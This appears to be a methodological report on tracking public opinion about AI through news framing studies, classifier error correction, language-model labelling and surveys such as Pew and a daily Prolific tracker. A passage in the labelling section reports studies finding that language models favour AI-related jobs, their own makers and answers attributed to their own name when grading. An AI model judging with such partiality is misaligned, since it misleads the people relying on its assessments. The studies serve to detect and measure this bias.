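Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, consulted people who work on AI about their candidate topics. Their corpus contained 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, all from 2018 to 2024. They used "discourse atoms" instead of LDA. These are clusters in a space of word embeddings, each summarised by the words nearest to it. They argue that this method can produce 100 or 200 coherent topics, whereas LDA typically loses coherence after 10 to 20. Prouteau and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that limit, since their students did better with LDA's 54-topic model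 than with its 10-topic one.

Between the summer of 2021 and 2023, Anthis and colleagues held 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, using topics from early versions of the models as prompts. They identified three debates in the texts and interviews. The debate about method is over whether AI comes from rules that experts design or emerges from training at massive scale. The debate about mind ranges from seeing AI as a mere tool to seeing it as a "digital mind". The debate about morality is especially over whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. In the interviews, professionals used these frames to assign responsibility for AI's effects and to explain their work to friends and family, which a word list could hardly have shown.

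The study's method is better suited to discovering frames than to counting them. Anthis coded the interviews alone, and he and his colleagues warn against demanding agreement between coders in interpretive research. That is reasonable for building a theory, but measuring whether the "slow down" frame grew by half last year requires written definitions and a second coder.

### Thirty years of hopes and fears

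Fast and Horvitz started with definitions in their study of the New York Times. They gathered all the articles published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million, and kept the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which came to more than 8,000. They used paragraphs because a sentence may refer to AI only as "it", and a reader may miss the relevant passage in a whole article.

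Three crowd workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales. They then marked which of eight hopes and seven concerns the paragraph expressed, such as better healthcare or humans losing control of powerful AI systems. These categories are less complete than full frames, since most cover a benefit or a problem without a remedy. Unlike topics, they have definitions that another reader can apply and dispute.

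The workers often disagreed, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many votes a label needed. In their test on military uses of AI, accepting one vote gave perfect recall but let in some false alarms. Requiring two votes removed the false alarms but lost many true cases, and requiring all three cut recall to 0.18. The perfect recall is partly an artefact, because they checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had flagged and so could not detect true cases that all three had missed. They chose to accept a single vote, mainly because many of the ideas were rare; loss of control, for example, came up only 231 times in 30 years.

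By this measure, the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Concern about jobs rose sharply in the later years, while complaints about AI's lack of progress declined from a peak in 1988. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout.

The tripling is based on only 231 mentions, fewer than eight a year. The one-vote rule also produces false positives, and Fast and Horvitz checked how many for military uses but not for loss of control. To see whether the trend held elsewhere, they trained a simple classifier on the newspaper labels and applied it to Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The classifier's precision was 0.8 in a sample of 100 posts. Fear of losing control became more common on Reddit too, which makes it less likely that the rise was specific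 to one newspaper, although the classifier would have reproduced any systematic errors in the workers' labels.

Later studies of news coverage found different trends in tone. Graves-Sandriman contrasts one by Chuan and colleagues, in which US news grew more negative between 2009 and 2018, with one by Korneeva and colleagues, in which British and US news grew more positive between 1980 and 2020. Both could be right, because coverage could grow more positive over four decades overall but more negative in the last one. The two studies also used different measures and newspapers.

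*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) coded which areas of life the New York Times and Wall Street Journal linked to generative AI, rather than the overall tone of their coverage. Effects on society and the economy came up most often. Results like these are easier to compare across studies than a single positive or negative score, if researchers share their codebooks.

### News before and after ChatGPT

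Frame semantics, a branch of linguistics, offers a way to automate part of this work. It uses "frame" in a narrower sense than Entman does, to mean a type of situation with standard roles. The sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" evokes the Warning frame, with artists as the Speaker and the use of AI-generated images as the Topic. The FrameNet database defines these frames and their roles, and software trained on it can label them in new text.

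Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, applied such software to 49,120 sentences mentioning AI. The sentences came from 5,846 articles published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch, on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without paywalls. The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842.

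The Warning frame's share of all frames tripled but remained small, rising from about 0.08% to 0.23%. The share for a wider set of danger frames, including risk, crime and weapons, rose from 1.76% to 2.19%. The share of articles containing at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. That comparison exaggerates the change because articles after the launch mentioned AI about a third more often, which gave each one more chances to include a danger frame.

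A danger frame also doesn't show whether AI is the threat or the protection against it. Two of the researchers therefore read 200 sentences with danger frames from each period. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Danger language had become about a quarter more common by the software's count, but the larger change was in AI's role, which human readers were needed to find. Part of the shift came from specific worries such as fraud, and part from vague references to the dangers of AI, which roughly doubled. These results describe news coverage, and journalists may write more about a risk even if it hasn't grown.

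The two readers had more trouble with language that describes AI as human-like, agreeing on only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute this to the readers' training. The computer scientist tended to see technical terms, such as "machine learning", where the social scientist saw a comparison with people. The share of sentences in which the software found human-like roles for AI fell from 3.22% to 2.33%. Much of the earlier figure came from one kind of story, in which image generators showed what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age, so the drop is weak evidence about whether journalists had become more careful.

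Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) examined human-like descriptions of language models in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*. They collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI, published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. They ran BERTopic 20 times, with an average overlap of 0.75 between runs, and sorted the resulting 316 clusters by hand into 24 "meta-frames". Many of these are closer to topics, such as education or industry, than to frames.

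The more informative part of the study examined sentences in which a language model was the grammatical subject. Nguyen and Wischnewski extracted 2,188 of these from the 1,631 articles in the corpus that centred on language models. They coded whether each sentence presented the model as an agent and whether it attributed a mind to it (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 and 0.78, respectively). Of the 1,631 articles, 45.5% presented a language model as an agent, but only 8.8% (0.8% of the full corpus) described one as having thoughts or similar mental states, and none described one as having feelings.

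This method misses human-like descriptions in which the model is not the subject, such as "she fell in love with ChatGPT", so the true share is probably higher. The study also shows why a count of such language is a poor measure of hype. Some articles repeated companies' claims and others used human-like terms as shorthand, but some used them to attack the technology, for instance by calling chatbots "bullshitters". The frequency of language about minds varied by outlet but not significantly by region, and the New York Times was among the heavier users.

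### Language models as frame coders

Language models could in principle apply a full codebook to whole articles, which would avoid many of the limits of methods based on word lists and grammar. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this on US news about the 2022 mpox outbreak, and the task is the same for news about AI.

Two researchers read 100 articles and wrote a codebook of seven frames, using Entman's four elements (problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy) to define each one. The frames included public health failure, racial disparities and human-interest stories. The researchers then coded another 100 articles separately, discussed their disagreements and recoded the articles. The first author's final labels became the standard for scoring the models. The table gives Cohen's kappa for frame coding and for the simpler task of deciding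 whether an article was really about mpox.

| Coder | Relevance | Frames, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, first round | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Two people, second round | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| DeBERTa, a fine-tuned transformer | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Naïve Bayes, a classifier based on word counts | 0.90 | 0.28 |

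Every program did well at judging relevance, and the one that only counts words beat the best general-purpose language model. Kunjar and colleagues conclude that human coders consistently outperformed the models at identifying frames. The averages support this for the second round, but the comparison favours the humans, because their score is the agreement between two coders who had already discussed their differences. One of those coders then supplied the labels used to score the models. Before that discussion, the two coders had agreed with each other slightly less than Claude later agreed with the final labels.

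The discussion itself seems to have mattered most. The models also did poorly on three frames that the coders had at first disagreed about, and giving the models human feedback or splitting a frame into simpler questions helped little. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best ones can do now. But a stronger model still couldn't use an understanding that two coders reached in conversation and never wrote into the codebook.

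Agreement also varied widely between frames, which the averages don't show. Claude's kappa was 0.88 for human-interest stories and 0.95 for racial disparities, compared with the human coders' second-round 0.90 for racial disparities. It was only 0.42 for debates about epidemic preparedness and 0.47 for sexual stigma and transmission, the most common frame. The high scores are based on few cases, since only 12 of the 100 articles contained the racial disparities frame and only nine contained the human-interest frame.

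Other studies have found the same unevenness. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), an audit of French headlines, compared automated annotators' agreement with two human coders to the coders' agreement with each other. The gap between the two was almost zero for rhetorical questions (0.002) and attributions of blame (0.012), but more than 0.13 for two other framing devices. Whether a model can code frames therefore depends on which frames a study needs.

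Validated coding has worked well on tasks with clear rules, such as labeling stance toward ChatGPT, which Rauchfleisch and colleagues checked on fresh tweets. Yüce and colleagues used Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, to decide which Reddit posts were about generative AI in education. Its kappa with the stricter of two annotators was 0.50, compared with 0.42 between the annotators. For frames, Kunjar and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 performed satisfactorily on press releases about COVID-19, and another in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on every frame-coding task, though its accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80% depending on the dataset. Coding that works well on one corpus therefore still needs to be validated on the next.

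Having a language model write the codebook is riskier. Kunjar and colleagues had Llama draft one from 100 articles, and five of the researchers' seven frames closely matched one of Llama's 11. BERTopic had matched four, but only as lists of keywords. Some of the matches were looser than they seemed. Llama's "Global health cooperation" dealt with obstacles to worldwide access to healthcare, while the researchers' "Global relations" covered both calls for cooperation and calls to put national interests first. When Llama labelled articles with each codebook, the labels differed. An analyst who switched codebooks while tracking support for cooperation could mistake the change of definition for a change in the news.

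## How labelling errors distort trends, and how to correct them

A measured trend can be wrong even when the codebook stays the same, because classifiers make mistakes and the rate of those mistakes can change. Two error rates matter here. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of truly hostile posts that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of all other posts that it correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of hostile posts, then

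observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the hostile posts the classifier catches, and the second is its false alarms. The classifier in the earlier example of 1,000 posts had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 740 / 800, or 0.925. The table shows what an analyst would see in that month and in three possible later months.

| | True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed share |
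|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20% | 0.80 | 0.925 | 22% |
| Only opinion changes | 30% | 0.80 | 0.925 | 29.25% |
| Only specificity changes | 20% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 28% |
| Opinion and sensitivity change | 30% | 0.56 | 0.925 | 22% |

When only opinion changes, the measure shows a rise of 7.25 points instead of 10. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows algebraically that constant error rates multiply any difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.725 here. This problem is fairly mild because the direction is still right. The third row is worse, because the measure rises by 6 points when opinion hasn't moved. An analyst who saw only the observed shares could easily mistake this for the real rise in the row above. The classifier's accuracy has fallen only from 90% to 84%, which many studies would accept. In the last row, the measure shows no rise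 even though opinion has risen.

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* used a RoBERTa classifier to find posts about AI's effects on society among 595,403 posts. The classifier's accuracy was 0.843, its precision 0.710 and its recall 0.795, which together imply a specificity of about 0.86. At that recall and specificity, a real change of 10 percentage points in the share of such posts would appear as a change of about 6.6 points.

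False alarms matter most for rare views. If 1% of posts express fear of losing control of AI, a classifier with the first month's error rates would flag 8.2% of all posts, and nine in ten of those flags would be wrong. A small drop in specificity would look like a large increase in the share of posts expressing this fear.

### Why error rates drift

Error rates can drift because people start using new words. *Opinions are Made to be Changed* (2021) found that a stance classifier for social media can lose up to 18% of its performance, in relative terms, within five years. Vocabulary about AI may change faster than that. "Slop" became a common insult for AI-generated content only around 2024, so a classifier trained earlier would probably miss many posts that use it. Measured hostility could then fall because people were expressing it in new words.

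Changes in who uses a platform can have the same effect, because sensitivity is an average over different kinds of posts. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of plainly hostile posts but only 50% of sarcastic ones. If a quarter of hostile posts are sarcastic, its sensitivity is 80%. If more sarcastic users join and that share rises to half, sensitivity falls to 70%, although the classifier has not changed. This is a realistic concern when measuring attitudes toward AI, since Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that people who joined the discussion of ChatGPT later were more sceptical and worked in different occupations. Posts written by AI could also cause drift, and *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* acknowledges that it could not reliably identify them on Reddit.

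The classifier can also change without the researcher knowing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how companies update hosted language models and their safety policies without changing the address or model name that customers use. It cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change in the version number. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT models identical prediction tasks over 18 months and found that an update on 20 November 2024 substantially changed a model's error within a day. Neither task involved labelling opinions, but a labelling prompt sent to the same models would be exposed to the same updates.

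Researchers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of a model, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", instead of "gpt-4o", which may point to a different version next month. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also recommends keeping a fixed set of texts with known labels and running it again whenever the model or its settings change. This set can reveal changes in the model, but not errors caused by new slang, because its texts never change. When a company retires a version, the safest course is to relabel the whole series with the replacement. A model that researchers can download and store avoids silent updates, but new vocabulary can still cause errors.

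### How much depends on the model and prompt

Even without drift, two researchers can reach different conclusions from the same texts because they chose different models or prompts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models perform 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one human labels supported. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%.

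Some of these errors are less serious than they seem, because Baumann and colleagues mostly judged conclusions by whether a difference was statistically significant, so p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 counted as opposite results. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they also occurred far from it. Depending on the model, the labels reversed the direction of a real difference in 4% to 16% of cases.

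The study also shows how easily a researcher could cheat. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 69.7%. Researchers could also cheat by trying several sentiment dictionaries and reporting only one, but rewording a prompt is quicker than finding another dictionary. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

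The models tested in the study are now well behind the best available, and stronger models made fewer errors, so the 31% figure is probably too high for the best current ones. But even highly accurate labels, with an F1 of 0.96, led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time on one task.

### Do language models favour AI, or their makers?

There is little direct evidence on whether language models label posts about AI, or about the companies that built them, more favourably than people do. The closest studies tested models on other tasks.

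Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10%, whereas the AI jobs in the comparison actually paid 2.7% more. A model that overestimates AI salaries may also tend to label ambiguous posts as favourable to AI, but we can't infer this from salary estimates alone.

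Models differ in how much they favour the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They scored partiality on a scale from 0 (impartial) to 1 (complete favouritism). Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek 0.08, Anthropic 0.05 and OpenAI 0.04, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism. They used other models to grade the answers and found no partiality among the graders. This is somewhat reassuring because grading resembles labelling, but they had not told the graders which model wrote each answer.

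Model names seem to matter when a grader can see them. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, gave AI agents four answers to each question, all written by one model but attributed to different ones. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked the answer attributed to Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one attributed to GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex favoured answers attributed to GPT-4o on a set of chat questions but not on the proofs. In a further test on the chat questions, both agents became impartial when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers.

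An analyst comparing attitudes to Claude and ChatGPT can test for biased labels by swapping the names, but can't simply delete them. If changing only "ChatGPT" to "Claude" gives a post a more favourable label, the labels are biased. This test works best on posts with no other clues to the company. Leaving the labelling model's own identity out of the prompt also helps. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found that GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name in word-association tests on ChatGPT's website, but not through the programming interface that researchers normally use. The preference returned when they told the model that it was ChatGPT.

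A constant bias of this kind would distort comparisons between companies more than it would distort a trend. But if a tracker switched from one company's model to another's, it could show a shift in opinion that never happened. Finke and Casper advise researchers to use models from more than one company when labelling politically sensitive texts.

### Correcting the estimates

The oldest remedy is to solve the formula for p:

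p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. It can require little hand-labelling, because an analyst can estimate the two error rates once and apply them to a whole corpus. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated GPT-5.4's error rates from 164 hand-labelled pairs of texts and used them to correct a figure based on 65,704 pairs.

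The correction assumes that the error rates stay constant, so it fails when they drift. In the first month of the earlier example, it correctly adjusts the observed 22% to the true 20%. Suppose specificity then falls to 0.85 unnoticed while the true share stays at 20%. The observed share is now 28%, and the formula with the old error rates gives (0.28 + 0.925 − 1) / 0.725, or 28.3%. The correction has increased the false rise from 6 points to 8.3. The formula also can't help if a classifier flags nothing, as happened in one batch examined by *Catching One in Five* (2026). For rare views, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that estimating a small false-alarm rate takes many hand-checked negatives.

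Hand-coding a random sample in every period solves the problem of drift. If coders label 300 random posts a month and 20% are hostile, 240 are not. In the example, the classifier would wrongly flag about 18 of these 240 as hostile in the first month and 36 in the second, and that increase should prompt the analyst to investigate. The coders' labels alone also give an unbiased estimate of the hostile share, if the sample is random and the coders are right.

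Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines machine labels with hand-coded ones. It starts with the machine's estimate for the whole corpus and subtracts the machine's average error in the hand-coded sample. Suppose the classifier flags 28% of a month's 100,000 posts as hostile. Coders read a random 500 and find 100 hostile posts, of which the classifier missed 20. It also flagged 60 harmless ones, so its count of 140 is 40 too high, or 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is therefore 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points. The analyst doesn't need to know why the classifier erred or whether it has become worse. In its basic form, the method assumes that the hand-coded posts come from the same population as the rest and that the classifier was not trained on them.

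If a classifier is poor, correcting for its errors can add more noise than its labels remove. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by estimating how much weight to give the classifier's labels, from none to full.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of these methods. Based on those formulas, the table shows how many hand labels the example would need each month for a margin of error of 3 points, if the true share is 20%, the machine-labelled corpus is very large and the analyst estimates the error rates afresh.

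| Method | Specificity 0.925 | Specificity 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 680 | 680 |
| Inverting the formula | 710 | 1,350 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 430 | 660 |
| PPI++ | 350 | 450 |

Inverting the formula takes more hand labels than not using the classifier at all. It saves work only if the analyst reuses old error rates, which is unsafe because those rates drift. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than inversion in large samples. Even so, a tracker that uses 430 hand labels a month would need about 5,000 a year. Measuring the change between two months to within 3 points would take about twice as many labels in each month.

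Design-based supervised learning is a closely related method for regressions, for example one that tests whether hostility rose faster in tabloids than in broadsheets. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proceed as follows:

1. They choose documents for hand-labelling at random, with a known probability for each.
2. They train a model to predict the human label from the machine's label and other information, and apply it only to documents it did not learn from.
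3. For each hand-labelled document, they divide the prediction error by the probability of selection and add the result to the prediction. Other documents keep their predictions.
4. They run the regression on these corrected values.

Suppose coders label a random 100 of 10,000 posts, so each post has a 0.01 probability of being labelled. If the model predicts 0.7 for a post that a coder then judges not hostile (0), the corrected value is 0.7 + (0 − 0.7) / 0.01, or −69.3. This value is meaningless as a label for one post, but it accounts for similar errors among the posts nobody checked, so the average over the corpus is unbiased.

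Documents needn't all have the same probability of being selected for hand-labelling, so a researcher can oversample rare posts about loss of control. But every document must have some chance of selection, so the corpus has to be available when the hand-labelling starts. A tracker that adds new documents each month therefore needs new hand labels each month.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, using 100 hand labels for each. On the misinformation dataset, the language model was 77.6% accurate, and using its labels directly biased the estimated share by 9 percentage points. The correction removed almost all of this bias. The corrected estimate had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 hand labels alone, so most of the benefit came from the hand labels.

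Baumann and colleagues are more pessimistic about such corrections. In their tests, design-based supervised learning and a similar method greatly reduced false findings but raised the rate of missed real ones by up to 60 percentage points, compared with mixing human and machine labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone led to wrong conclusions least often, about 20% of the time on average. In theory, a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as human labels alone, but the tuning is uncertain in small samples. For a tracker with a few hundred human labels a month, it makes sense to publish the estimate from human labels alone beside the corrected one.

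All these methods rely on the coders being correct, but coders can drift too. They get tired, leave and are replaced, or gradually interpret the codebook differently. Mixing some of last year's posts into each new batch, without telling the coders which ones they are, would show whether the same post still gets the same label.

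## Surveys that track opinion on AI

People who answer a survey state their own views, so pollsters don't need a classifier to label multiple-choice answers. Their main difficulties are getting the right people to answer and wording the questions fairly.

### Who answers

Most pollsters recruit from panels, which are standing lists of people who take surveys. To build a probability panel, a company picks addresses or phone numbers at random from a list that covers almost everyone, and invites only people at those addresses or numbers. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) describes a British panel of this kind, based on Royal Mail's list of addresses, and says the method is relatively expensive. An opt-in panel accepts anyone who signs up, usually for pay. It is cheaper and faster, but the standard theory of sampling error requires knowing each member's chance of having joined, which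 nobody can calculate for an opt-in panel.

A random sample can still mislead if many people don't reply. For a new annual survey, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) wrote to 83,694 randomly chosen addresses and got 30,698 usable questionnaires from about a quarter of the households. If people who like technology were more likely to reply, random selection would not have removed that bias.

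Pollsters correct for some imbalances by weighting. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts twice and each older adult's counts 0.89 times. This works when the young people who answered resemble the ones who didn't. Weights for age also don't correct for other differences, such as how much time people spend online.

An online sample can be badly off on one question about AI and accurate on another. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the report on an older UK tracker, surveyed 4,947 people online and a small separate sample of people who barely use the internet by telephone. Among online respondents, 39% expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 29% for the worse, compared with 17% and 51% of telephone respondents. Yet the two groups gave almost the same answers about AI's effect on society, which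 43% of each expected to be positive.

Most trackers are repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters ask a new sample the same question each time. In a panel study, they interview the same people again. A tracker that draws a new sample from a probability panel for each wave is still a repeated cross-section. If support stays at 50%, repeated cross-sections can't show whether nobody changed their mind or a tenth of the public switched in each direction. Repeat interviews can, but some people drop out, and those who stay may start paying more attention to AI because pollsters keep asking about it.

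### How large a change must be

Random samples differ by chance even when opinion stands still. For two independent simple random samples, a change in a percentage is statistically significant at the usual 95% level if it exceeds

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. With 1,000 people in each survey and shares near 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.00025 + 0.00025), or about 4.4 percentage points. A rise from 48% to 52% could easily be chance, although each survey on its own has a margin of only 3.1 points. A tracker that repeats 20 questions should also expect about one "significant" change per wave when nothing has happened.

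Weighting raises the threshold, because a few heavily weighted people can move the result. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), the results sheet of a YouGov poll, gives a common adjustment, which divides the sample size by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The poll had 1,136 respondents and a CV of 0.37, so it was about as precise as an unweighted poll of 1,000.

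The loss of precision can be much greater. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives a margin of error of 2.9 points for a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.1 points, so the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people. If two surveys of 1,000 people lost precision at the same rate, a change between them would need to exceed 6 points, instead of 4.4, to be statistically significant.

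Interviewing the same people twice makes it possible to detect smaller changes in opinion, because each person's answers are correlated between waves. With a correlation of 0.7, the threshold for 1,000 unweighted respondents falls to 2.4 points. None of these figures account for a biased sample or a badly worded question.

### A daily measure of support

Annual surveys can miss a shift in opinion that reverses within a year or two. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey of American adults that has run every day since 18 April 2024. Each day, a program invites 11 new people, chosen at random from about 90,000 eligible users of Prolific, an opt-in site. They earn 30 cents for a survey that takes about two minutes. Other programs then download the answers, publish the anonymised data and update a public web page without human help.

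For the main question, people choose one of seven answers to show how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and Jones converts the answers to a scale from −3 to +3. By 31 May 2026, 8,551 people had taken part. Average support fell from 0.99 over the first 30 daily estimates to 0.46 over the last 30, so the public represented by these answers still leaned towards support, but about half as strongly.

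With only 11 respondents, a single day's average can be wrong by almost a full point. The 30-day averages are also less precise than the paper reports. It gives them margins of error of about 0.05, but its comparison of men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6, which makes the margin for an average of 330 answers about 0.18. The difference between two such averages has a margin of about 0.25. The fall of 0.53 is twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

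The decline seems to have started in spring 2025. Jones fitted two connected straight lines to the daily averages and estimated that they met on 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, which puts the turning point between about mid-March and late May. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year before the turning point and fell by about 0.98 points a year afterwards. He calls this analysis speculative, and two straight lines are a simplification, but a statistical test did find a change of slope.

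In June 2025, PR Newswire's press release *New Study by Dr. Jason Jeffrey Jones Tracks Daily Support for AI* (2025) reported "a clear upward trend in support for AI" in the first year of data from the same series. That year ended in April 2025, almost exactly at the estimated peak. If the later estimate is right, support had been falling for two months when the release came out. The rise was probably real among Prolific users, but it was a poor predictor of support in the following year.

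Jones has since made a testable forecast of +0.01 for December 2026 by assuming that the decline continues. He describes the decline as a drop from +1.5 to +0.5 over 25 months, but the starting level in his results is 0.99. The +1.5 figure is closer to the peak that the fitted lines imply.

The series is more reliable for the direction of opinion than for its level. People aged 65 and over are about 5% of respondents but more than a fifth of American adults, and the daily figures are unweighted averages. People who do small online tasks for money may also have more to fear from AI than most people do. One respondent wrote that AI had killed his career as a writer. A change in the mix of people on Prolific would distort the trend too.

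Among the 5,965 people who gave written explanations, the odds of mentioning water or electricity rose about 6.5-fold a year. This suggests growing concern about data centres, though a word search can't distinguish complaints about electricity use from praise for AI that might save electricity.

### The long-running trackers

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It uses a probability panel and interviewed 3,488 people in June 2026. The table shows the percentage who said they were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

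| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular. The national figure was the same in 2026 as in 2023, but concern had risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Margins of error are larger for age groups than for the whole sample, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

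Pew's annual figures neither confirm nor rule out a peak in support in spring 2025. The national changes since 2023 are too small to distinguish from chance, and worry about AI in daily life, which Pew measures, is a different attitude from support for its development. The two series do agree about younger respondents, among whom support fell faster in Jones's data. Agreement between an opt-in sample and a probability panel is better evidence than either series alone.

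Gallup also uses a probability panel for its AI surveys with Bentley University. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, while Pew's measure of concern barely moved. These results are compatible because someone can think AI's benefits match its harms and still worry about it.

Ipsos tracks opinion on AI across many countries, and in 2025 it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% in a year. The set of countries has changed over time, which can change the global figure even if opinion stays the same. If Ipsos replaced three countries at 45% with three at 80%, an equally weighted average of 30 countries would rise by 3.5 points. Figures for individual countries avoid this problem.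 Between 2022 and 2025, the share rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. Online samples can also be unrepresentative of a country's population. In a separate global survey in the same report, Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated.

The older UK tracker shows how a headline figure can jump for reasons that may have little to do with opinion. UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* reported that in the 2023 wave, 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 25% expected a negative one and 58% were neutral. A year later, DSIT put the figures at 43% positive, 33% negative and about 20% neutral. Each wave had more than 4,000 online respondents, so sampling error can't explain the change, and it seems unlikely that so many people made up their minds in a year. One possible cause is a change in how analysts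 grouped the answers. The 2024 question used a scale from 0 to 10, and counting only 5 as neutral gives a far smaller neutral group than counting everything from 3 to 7.

Pollsters can at least show where such breaks occur. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) uses a dotted line to mark where Pew changed its question about using ChatGPT. The DSIT survey that samples random addresses should eventually provide a stronger British series, but it has only one year of results so far.

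### American opinion in autumn 2026

Several organisations polled Americans in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, and most people in every poll wanted AI to be developed more slowly or regulated more tightly. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly".

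Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those surveyed, 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. The combined 77% is well above AP-NORC's 64%, but the questions differ. Someone who thinks the pace is about right might still prefer caution when an option mentions safety.

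Quinnipiac also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though people can be concerned without expecting a catastrophe or thinking about one often. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% picked humans using AI to do harm and 33% picked AI agents acting on their own. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup's figure in 2024 was 31%, but Gallup let people answer that the harm and good were equal.

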